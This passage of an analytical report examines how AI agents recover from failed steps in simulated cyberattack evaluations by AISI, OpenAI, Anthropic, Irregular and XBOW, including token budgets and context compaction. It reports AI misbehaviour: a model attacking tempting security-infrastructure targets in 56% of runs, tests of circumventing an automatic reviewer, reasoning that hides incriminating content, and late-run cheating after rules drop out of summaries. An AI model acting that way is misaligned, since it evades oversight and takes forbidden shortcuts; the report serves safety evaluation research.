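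The estimates have several weaknesses. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The trend also rests on few models, although leaving out any one of them kept the February figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. By May 2026, the suite had become too easy. Even with the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

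The token limit keeps results comparable across years, but an agent that could have repaired a mistake with another million tokens counts as a failure. Since recent models make the most use of larger budgets, the trend under the limit may understate any improvement in recovery.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber ranges are better for studying recovery because errors have more time to accumulate. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has 7 steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on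 both ranges.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. In May, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint of the same model, a version saved later in its development.

| Model | Runs finished on The Last Ones | Runs finished on Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |
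| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With only ten runs, a result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true completion rate anywhere between about 11% and 60%. If the two Mythos checkpoints had been equally good, a gap as wide as the one between 3 and 6 would still have appeared about 37% of the time. A real improvement is more likely because the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. AISI concludes that capability can jump without a new model release. Comparing "older" with "newer" models by name can therefore miss changes within one model.

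The average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of finished runs. The first Mythos checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Three of the ten Mythos runs reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. If every step had been equally risky, a completion rate of 3 in 10 would imply a 96.3% chance of passing each one, and the failed runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average, earlier than they did. If Opus 4.6 had an equal chance of failing at each step and averaged 16 steps, about one run in five should have reached the end, but none of the ten did.

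Both results suggest that a few hard steps in the middle and later parts of the range stopped the agents, rather than errors spread evenly along the chain. This evidence is weak, with ten runs per model, but it affects how to interpret the gains. A model stopped by one hard step may lack a skill it needs, in which case better general recovery would not help. Better recovery would help if the model could find a way around the step.

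The first Mythos checkpoint had the same kind of failure on Cooling Tower. AISI reported that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, before it had a real chance to attack the industrial equipment. AISI therefore warns against concluding that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. The result shows where the agent got stuck, but not whether it misunderstood the obstacle, lacked the skill to pass it, or gave up on a route that would have worked.

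In July 2026, AISI compared closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but got less far on the range than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5.

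AISI notes that step counts alone cannot show whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for a particular step or the ability to plan and carry out a long task. The open-weight models may have the security skill but recover or plan less well over long runs, though AISI does not conclude this. Because the comparison covers few ranges, AISI also treats it as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks. The same caution applies to the step counts of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

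Failed steps also have fewer consequences on these ranges than in a real intrusion. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and agents are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. An agent can therefore fail noisily and try again until it runs out of tokens. On a monitored network, some of those failed attempts would get it noticed and shut out, so any recovery rate from these ranges would overstate how often agents recover there.

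The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes a chart from AISI's July comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 complete nearly all of The Last Ones simulation. AISI needed a harder test to tell the strongest models apart.

### What the US institute has tested

AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, has published less on long chains of steps. Its most useful result on recovery is still from a 2024 joint test, in which it counted how many successes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models would have lost under shorter message limits. AISI and its US partner also published a joint test of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in December 2024.

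In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model a known vulnerability and measures how often it develops a complete working exploit. According to AISI, Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed models from US developers on cyber capability.

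ExploitBench covers exploit writing, the stage at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got stuck in one of AISI's 2024 tests. An exploit seldom works on the first try, so a good score probably requires some repair. But the score is again a success rate, and it does not cover the part of an intrusion where an agent must move through a network and revise its overall plan.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building the range with help from the US security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Zero Energy has stronger protections than The Last Ones, including defensive software on its machines and a dedicated workstation for its administrators.

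The most important difference for recovery is that AISI planted no route to the goal on Zero Energy. On The Last Ones, the designers had arranged the vulnerabilities into a sequence, so every obstacle had a known solution. An agent on Zero Energy had to find its own route, starting without login details. Its only objective was to gain administrative control of the network's research section.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut one further run short.

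Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429 per solve, so the newer model was nearly three times as fast and cost about 60% less. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range.

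GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, but a model with a true completion rate of 78% would do the same in about one in 20 such tests. The result is still much stronger than the 6 out of 10 that the best Mythos Preview checkpoint achieved on an easier range. A larger token budget does not explain the difference, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used fewer tokens than AISI had allowed on The Last Ones.

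#### What AISI reports about failed steps

In a technical report quoted by Help Net Security, AISI wrote that the models attacked the hardened services by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, combining what they had learned on different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. Help Net Security adds that, according to AISI, none of its earlier ranges had produced this kind of behaviour. Mathur reports that AISI also saw both models adapt to unfamiliar problems.

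Tool repair is the clearest case of recovery in this account. When a tool does not work, the step that depends on it fails, and an agent that fixes the tool and then completes the step has recovered.

Testing a hypothesis is harder to classify. When an experiment shows that a route is closed, the agent has learned something and may be closer to the goal. Some coders would count this as a failed step followed by a recovery, and others as a successful step in an investigation. The number of recoveries on Zero Energy would depend heavily on this choice, because an agent that has to find its own route will rule out many others.

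Completed runs are also indirect evidence of recovery. An agent that works for 15 hours on a network with no known route will almost certainly make mistakes, and in every run they completed, the Astra models overcame any that would have stopped them. All of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs succeeded, but the fastest took about a third of the median time, which suggests that the runs differed a good deal in how much unproductive work they contained. The agent may also have found a shorter route in the fastest run, and time alone does not distinguish the two explanations.

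It is harder to say that the Astra models recover better than their predecessors. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, but those ranges had planted routes and gave agents less reason to do their own research, so both the model and the test had changed. GPT-5.6 Sol is a better comparison because it faced the same network, where it failed every time. It may have recovered poorly from failed steps, by giving up on promising routes or repeating bad ones, or it may have lacked the knowledge to find a route however long it persisted. Counting the failed steps in its runs and recording how each one ended would help to decide between these explanations.

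#### Conditions that favoured the models

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results do not describe the versions available to the public. This limits conclusions about risk more than conclusions about recovery, because safeguards mainly affect whether a model will attempt an attack.

A mistake in the range's configuration had a larger effect on the test. The agents had no login details at the start, but they could already reach internal systems, so they could skip the stage in which an attacker breaks in from outside. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models in effect began from "a position of assumed compromise". The completion rates therefore cover only the remaining steps of the attack, and the runs provide little evidence of how the agents would recover from failures at the outer edge of the network.

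Zero Energy had automatic protective software but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that isolates sensitive login data, because it did not work well with the range's virtual machines, and the systems lacked the security updates released since September. The network was small, had no real users and used none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. Help Net Security lists all of these among AISI's own caveats. The lack of a security team matters most for recovery because, as on The Last Ones, an agent could fail repeatedly without anyone reacting. Trying many ideas and discarding most of them might work much less well against a team that investigates alerts.

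Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation and give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also expected such attacks to be detectable, Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, though detection helps only if defenders respond in time.

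Other conditions may have held the models back. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, so the agents could not look up solutions. This also removed one of the shortcuts AISI had found in its other tests. Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could have improved the results. In the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside it. Comparing the two would show how much the unintended access had helped.

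## Reports from developers, contractors and security firms

AI developers also test their own models for intrusion skills before release, often with outside firms doing part of the work. They publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. A few of these reports describe individual runs as well as scores. The developers and outside firms all have an interest in the results, though not always the same one. A high score helps advertise a model, but it can also oblige the developer to delay parts of a release and add safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

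### OpenAI's simulated network

OpenAI's closest equivalent to AISI's ranges is a test named Cyber Range, in which a model must carry out a complete operation in an emulated network. OwnYourAI reports combined pass rates of 60% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released between November 2025 and February 2026. These total scores don't show how the failed runs went wrong. The drop from 60% to 53% is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) that GPT-5.2-Codex works better over long tasks and has "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities", though it may be due to chance if there were few runs.

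These scores are even harder to compare with those of earlier models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), that model was the first that OpenAI trained to work across several context windows, by compacting its history, for millions of tokens in one task. An earlier model that ran out of context could not repair a late mistake, however good it was at repairs.

OpenAI lists the Cyber Range among its tests for GPT-5.5, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not include it. OpenAI had also dropped its capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, a test on known flaws in web applications, because models were scoring close to the maximum. Most of the replacements measure how well a model finds or exploits individual software flaws. The only multi-stage intrusion scenarios in the Astra card come from Irregular, so OpenAI's own series of network tests does not cover its strongest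 model.

For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also replaced single scores with curves that show performance at different levels of reasoning effort. It warned that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those in earlier cards. Models in the same card were usually given the same test, but comparisons across several cards mix changes in the models with changes in the tests.

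### Changed routes and blocked steps

The Astra card does describe in some detail one run in which Astra recovered from a failure. The run was part of ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test that AISI and CAISI used on Kimi K3. OpenAI's version covers 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Astra received a description of one flaw and its patch but failed to build a working exploit. It then recalled a different flaw and used that one to reach the goal.

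The agent abandoned a failed route and succeeded with another in the same run, which fits the definition of recovery. OpenAI says the case suggests that the 100% score may be too high, because the model had probably seen these old flaws in training. Both readings can be right, since the agent did change routes but took the new one from memory, which would have helped less against software with unpublished flaws.

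The same run would have counted as a failure on ExploitGym, a larger test with 869 challenges, because a judge checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. ExploitBench also gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts reaches the final goal, so its score combines successes from repairing a failed step with successes from starting over.

In its longest tests, OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system. Researchers who work with an agent normally steer it away from dead ends, but here OpenAI barred its experts from offering ideas or influencing the direction of the work, so Astra had to get out of dead ends by itself. It could use up to 64 subagents, copies that work on parts of a task, and it succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours.

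Astra first succeeded against the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted its exploit to the official version in another 12 hours, but only after the experts had noticed the problem and asked it to. OpenAI does not report how many runs failed or how many routes Astra abandoned, so a recovery rate cannot be calculated from the two successes.

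OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two other tests relevant to what a model does when it cannot proceed. In one, each run begins just after an automatic reviewer has refused an action during an office task. The model can stop, look for a safer alternative, retry a similar command, or exploit a weak setting to get around the reviewer. OpenAI counts the last two as failures. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. The test resembles fault injection, since every run starts from the same blocked step, but a model can pass it by giving up, which is never true of a cyber range.

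The other test used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks by legitimate means. A comparison that counted such shortcuts as success would therefore overstate Sol's ability. OpenAI cautions in the system card that a model that shows no failures in its alignment tests will not necessarily behave reliably elsewhere, partly because it may recognise that it is being tested.

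The card also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. This will make transcripts harder to use, because a coder looking for moments when an agent recognises a mistake may find fewer in newer transcripts even if the agents notice just as many mistakes.

### Anthropic's models

Anthropic relied on outside testers to try at least two of its models on simulated networks. Before the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, external partners tested the model on private ranges with weaknesses like those of real networks, such as outdated software. It was the first model to complete one of these ranges from start to finish, according to *Section 3*, a set of notes on the model's system card. In a newsletter, kenhuangus reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that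 would have taken an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic concluded that the model could attack small company networks with weak security by itself.

For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic shared an early checkpoint with AISI. The system card reprints AISI's findings from three ranges, according to the blogger onyxdigital in *It was in the system card*. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, as in its earlier tests, so these findings are easier to compare with results for other models than Anthropic's own tests are.

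The most useful result on failed routes comes from a test without a network. Anthropic measured how often its models could exploit flaws in Firefox 147, then repeated the test without the two flaws that models had exploited most often. According to *Section 3*, Mythos Preview still had some success in 85.2% of attempts, but its rate of full success, which meant running its own code, fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better without the two flaws, reaching 12.0% compared with 7.6% for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

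The proposed explanation is that Sonnet 4.6 could identify the two most promising flaws but not exploit them, and that once those flaws were gone, it searched more widely and found something it could use. If so, it struggled in the original test because it did not abandon a route beyond its skill, the same fixation that *AutoPT* described in 2024. Measuring how long Sonnet 4.6 spent on each flaw would test this hypothesis. Mythos Preview had a different limit. It found other routes when the best ones were gone, but most of them took it only part of the way.

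Later Anthropic cards emphasise similar tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the Firefox test and one based on OSS-Fuzz. All four concern the discovery or exploitation of individual flaws. SecurityWeek reports that, on the OSS-Fuzz test, Opus 5 came close to the earlier Mythos 5 at finding flaws but fell well behind at turning them into exploits. A model's rank can therefore change from one stage of an intrusion to the next, and a good score for finding flaws does not show that a model will cope when its exploit fails.

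### Irregular's scenarios

Irregular has tested a series of OpenAI models on scenarios designed partly to measure recovery. It bases each scenario on a real incident, which it turns into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions for each step. It then builds a new environment with realistic software, monitoring tools that react to the attacker and, in some cases, simulated employees. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* lists dead-end planning, poor troubleshooting and wrong choices between branches among the failures the benchmark records. Irregular acknowledges that its tools for measuring how errors accumulate are still coarse. It keeps the scenarios private, which prevents models from learning them in training but also prevents other researchers from checking the results.

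Irregular also runs short tasks with a single objective. The table shows the average success rates on these tasks next to the scenario results, for every model with published figures on either.

| Model | Scenarios solved at least once | Average success on scenarios | Network tasks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Avoiding detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | none | 0% | 79% | 80% | 49% |
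| GPT-5.3-Codex | none | 0% | 86% | 72% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | not published | not published | 100% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | 7 of 11 | 28% | 98% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with Astra | 6 of 10 | 27% | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | 59% | 100% | 100% | 52% |

Irregular wrote most directly about recovery when evaluating the two oldest models. Its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex found that the model had the individual techniques but could not reliably order and adapt them over a long run. Its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex reports that the model often found a plausible way in but consistently failed to adapt "when earlier assumptions proved incorrect". The same model had scored 80% on OpenAI's Cyber Range. The two results need not conflict, since the tests differ, but they show how much a model's apparent ability to complete an intrusion depends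 on who built the network.

The scores alone do not establish that poor recovery was the problem, so Irregular's diagnosis has to rest on what its testers saw in the runs. An agent that succeeds at 80% of single tasks and never recovers from a failure would complete a chain of ten such tasks in about 11% of runs, and a chain of 20 in about 1%. A model with no special weakness in long runs could therefore have solved none of the scenarios. The scaffold also changed. GPT-5.3-Codex ran in OpenAI's own command-line agent with up to 1,000 tool calls, while its two predecessors ran in Irregular's agent.

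Scenario results then improved with each release. GPT-5.4-Thinking completed some scenarios, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that its performance declined over long sequences. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports, without giving numbers, that GPT-5.5 solved more scenarios at a lower cost per success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* still describes that model as unreliable at many complete operations.

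#### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Astra with Sol on the same versions of the tests. Irregular describes the scenarios as a test of planning, adaptation and "recovery from intermediate failures", but it reports only how often each model succeeded, not how many steps failed, how many of those failures the agents recovered from, or how many attempts each model had.

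If all ten scenarios count equally, Sol succeeded in about 45% of its attempts on the six scenarios that it solved at least once, and Astra in about 66% on its nine. A model that has solved a scenario once has the skills for it, so better luck, fewer errors or better recovery could have turned its failed attempts into successes. Astra had fewer such failures. Its perfect averages on two of the three types of short task suggest that at least part of the gain came from making fewer errors. Results on the third type, avoiding detection, hardly improved, and both of the short tasks that Astra never solved must have been of that type.

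Irregular's newest suite, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges that target current commercial and open-source products, with no planted flaws and no known attack paths. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Outside the Elite group, predicted difficulty did not match the models' results. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. As on Zero Energy, a solved challenge probably involves some recovery, but it may also involve a lucky first guess. Irregular does not publish a count of abandoned routes, which would distinguish the two.

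OpenAI also reports Irregular's estimate that Astra's cost per successful solution across all three suites was about a third of Sol's. The estimate assumes the same price per token for both models, so it compares how much text they used, not what a customer would pay. If it includes failed attempts, much of the saving comes from Astra's higher success rate. On the scenarios, a model that succeeds 59% of the time instead of 27% needs fewer than half as many attempts per success. The rest of the saving would come from Astra using less text per attempt, as one would expect of an agent that makes fewer errors or drops hopeless routes sooner.

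Under the same model name, Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges in Irregular's earlier report and 34 of 226 in its September report. If the 29 additional challenges were the only difference, Sol would have had to solve 15 of them after solving fewer than one in ten of the others. Something else probably changed, such as the scaffold, the number of attempts or the selection of challenges. The earlier report used the results of whichever scaffold worked best. Comparisons within the September report are therefore much safer than comparisons between the two reports.

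Irregular carried out the Astra assessment with OpenAI, thanked the company for its commitment to testing, and did not state who paid. Leading AI developers also use Irregular's system for scoring the difficulty of security tasks, according to its *Introducing SOLVE+*. Irregular therefore has a commercial interest in the field relying on its tests, though its early reports include results unflattering to OpenAI's models.

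### XBOW's test of Mythos Preview

Anthropic invited XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, to examine Mythos Preview before its release. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports the findings of a team of ten experts. For its main benchmark, XBOW runs its own agents against versions of open-source web applications with known flaws. To pass, an agent must demonstrate a working exploit within 80 actions, each a command or a short program.

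Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the applications' source code. These figures don't measure recovery, because a miss is counted both when an agent never looked in the right place and when it found the flaw but could not repair a faulty exploit. Mythos Preview also needed far fewer actions than Opus 4.6 to find flaws, but that could be because it made fewer mistakes or because it repaired them faster.

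Another part of the test helps to separate the two. XBOW took away the agents' access to the running website and left them only the source code, which was enough to identify every flaw in this set. Without the site, an agent cannot try an exploit, see it fail and correct it. All the models did worse, by a larger margin than when XBOW removed the source code instead, but Mythos Preview's results fell least. Part of its lead seems to come from getting an exploit right without trial and error, which in the chain model is a higher p, not a higher r. This inference is not certain, because a live site also gives an agent information about the application that is unrelated to its mistakes. Ziegler reads the result as evidence that the model is strong at reading code.

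XBOW has an interest in the importance of live access, since its product provides it. Its choice of models also affects the comparison. It left Opus 4.7 out of its chart because that model interacts with XBOW's system in an unusual way, but it included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes a chart of the odds of finding a flaw, that is, the ratio of hits to misses. Mythos Preview is near 11 to 1 (a success rate of about 92%) and GPT-5.5 is at roughly 7.5 to 1 (about 88%). Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and other earlier models fall between 2 to 1 and 5 to 1.

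When XBOW adjusted for the estimated price of running each model, Mythos Preview no longer came first. Ziegler advises that it is often better to let GPT-5.5 run as long as it needs, or to let a cheaper model try several times, than to pay for a single attempt by Mythos Preview.

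## How much of the gain comes from longer runs

Ziegler suggests either letting a model run as long as it needs or letting a cheaper one try several times. A longer run gives the model room to recover, whereas a new attempt starts with no record of the earlier mistake and can avoid it only by chance.

With a larger token budget, an agent can retry a failing step with a changed command or try another route when one is closed. Long runs eventually exceed the context window, so the scaffold replaces older turns with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary keeps the right findings, the agent can correct a mistake long after the original record is gone.

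In the chain model with p = 0.9 and no repairs, ten fresh runs raise the chance of finishing all 32 steps at least once from 3% to about 30%, and take up to 97 steps on average. The agent with three repair attempts per failure finishes 67% of the time in a single run, which averages fewer than 38 steps. Restarting is better when the agent has settled on a false belief, because the belief stays in the record for the rest of the run and every retry may fail for the same reason.

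### The AISI and Irregular study

AISI and Irregular published their joint study of budgets in March 2026. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of its private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both managed long histories in much the same way.

Older models mostly levelled off but gained something from larger token budgets, while newer ones were still improving at the largest. Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The 8% of AISI's tasks that agents solved only with more than 10 million tokens fit this trend. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, about five points per doubling. At that rate, the next five points would take another 50 million tokens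 per run.

As background to the study, AISI attributes the older models' plateaus partly to poor recovery. The experiment measured success against budget and did not count failed steps, so it does not test this explanation. AISI has better evidence that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model, because it compared models on the same type of scaffold. It also warns that its samples are too small to estimate success rates precisely.

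The average AISI run cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. On difficult tasks, the cost per success first fell and then rose as the budget grew, as AISI had expected.

### Seven benchmarks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 12 models and seven sets of tasks. The team, mostly from AISI, ran six models on five sets outside security. For security, they reused AISI's results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks (ten models, up to 50 million tokens) and on The Last Ones (five models, up to 100 million tokens).

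Researchers can plot success rate against token budget from one set of long runs. They record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, then count the share of runs that had succeeded by each smaller budget. The curve can never fall as the budget grows, because a run that has succeeded still counts at every larger budget. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) instead started each agent afresh and made it keep working until it had spent its budget. Most agents levelled off or got worse, partly because they lost correct answers they had found earlier. Such losses matter less in capture-the-flag tasks, where the correct flag ends the run.

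On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, though a model needed to gain only one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens to count as improving. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview probably had little room left to improve because it had already completed most of the range.

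McFadyen and colleagues also split the progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is how often it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them. In their fitted trend for capture-the-flag tasks of average difficulty, reach rises by 49 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest, reliability rises by 22 points, and the number of tokens needed falls by about three quarters. On the 27 tasks that every model could solve, the number of tokens needed fell by about 60%.

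Newer models did better under the same token limit, so longer runs cannot by themselves explain these gains. The fall in tokens on the 27 shared tasks suggests fewer errors, quicker repairs or more concise output.

On the five sets outside security, the researchers could also separate some effects of the test's rules. The table gives the gains in percentage points, except in the first column for HealthBench, which uses HealthBench's own scoring scale. The gains in the columns overlap because extra submissions use some of the extra tokens.

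| Tasks | Budget raised beyond the usual level | Further submissions after the first | Ten short runs instead of one long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command line) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

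The table has no column for compaction because the researchers never switched it off. The scaffold summarised the record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, so the gain from a larger budget includes any benefit or harm from compaction.

In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each submitted answer was right. Of the TerminalBench runs that failed despite this feedback, 61% ended because the agent had submitted at least three equivalent answers in a row, and the rest ran out of tokens. The agents that repeated themselves had been told their answer was wrong and kept giving it, much like those that submitted three wrong flags in the Shanghai test. A larger token budget would probably not have helped many of them.

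### Checking one's own work

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, suggests that extra compute helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in code, mathematics and security. An agent testing an exploit sees at once whether it worked, but one giving medical advice gets no such signal, and on HealthBench every model levelled off within its usual budget.

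The other results fit this idea less well. SWE-Bench Pro gives agents code to run, yet nearly doubling its usual budget of about 16 million tokens added almost nothing, perhaps because agents had already made their gains within that large budget. Humanity's Last Exam offers no tools for checking an answer, but scores there rose substantially, especially when the tester told the model which answers were wrong. The agents spent most of these runs giving one short answer after another, which is closer to repeated guessing than to repair. Splitting the tokens among ten separate runs worked better still. AISI lists where and why computing helps as an open question.

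### Human time and tokens

AISI compared the time a skilled person would need for a task with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it, across 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The number of tokens was roughly proportional to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

AISI adds a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. These figures rise much faster with task length than the fitted relation does, so they are at best a rough guide. AISI said the full analysis was forthcoming.

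The successful run that uses the fewest tokens on a task probably contains few wasted steps. If even such runs need more tokens on longer tasks, a rising curve may show only that a bigger budget lets agents finish longer tasks. For instance, no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A forum post, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, also distinguishes using more compute on a given task from taking on longer tasks.

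The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. Raising AISI's usual cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the estimated 80% time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. The fitted trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget, so roughly three eighths of the growth measured at 50 million tokens appeared only in longer runs. This is the closest thing to a direct estimate of how much of the gain depends on run length, but it is rough because the 14-hour figure is longer than any task in the suite.

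*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, reports that the performance of models from every period eventually levels off. The largest useful budget has grown, but MIRI found no consistent trend in the gain per token. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, by contrast, the gain per tenfold increase in tokens rose with almost every new model. MIRI also found that larger models gain more per token on harder, longer tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

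### What summaries lose

Compaction makes very long runs possible, but it can also cause failed steps. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took runs that had succeeded, replaced the record partway through with a summary and had the agent continue. Twelve models completed the task 56.7% of the time on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5, 68.5%. Some of the failures might have happened with the full record too, because agents' results vary from run to run.

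*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) controlled for this variation. At 590 points where a summary was due, it restored the same state of a set of simulated everyday apps and let the agent continue several times, both with the recent record intact and with the summary. The agent's first action was blocked or erroneous about 11 more times per 100 continuations with the summary than with the intact record. The rate was still higher at the fifth action, the last one measured.

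A good scaffold seems to limit the damage from compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five methods on long research and programming tasks, and none did better than letting the model write its own summary. For two models with context windows of a million tokens, starting compaction earlier or later made no measurable difference. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had the smallest window of the three models, did worse when compaction started earlier. On one set of tasks, the first summary dropped about a third of the rules against cheating, and later summaries dropped more. An agent late in a long run may therefore take a forbidden shortcut because its summary no longer includes the rule against it, so late solves need especially careful checks for cheating.

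An agent that keeps the evidence can still fail by misreading it. *Big Enough to Break Out* examined stalled runs of an older penetration-testing agent and found that the main obstacle was how the agent chose and committed to a hypothesis, rather than lost context. In one run, the agent mistook part of a web address inside a program for a location in memory and spent the rest of the run pursuing that mistake. More tokens would have helped only if the agent had come to doubt its interpretation.

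### One long run or several fresh ones

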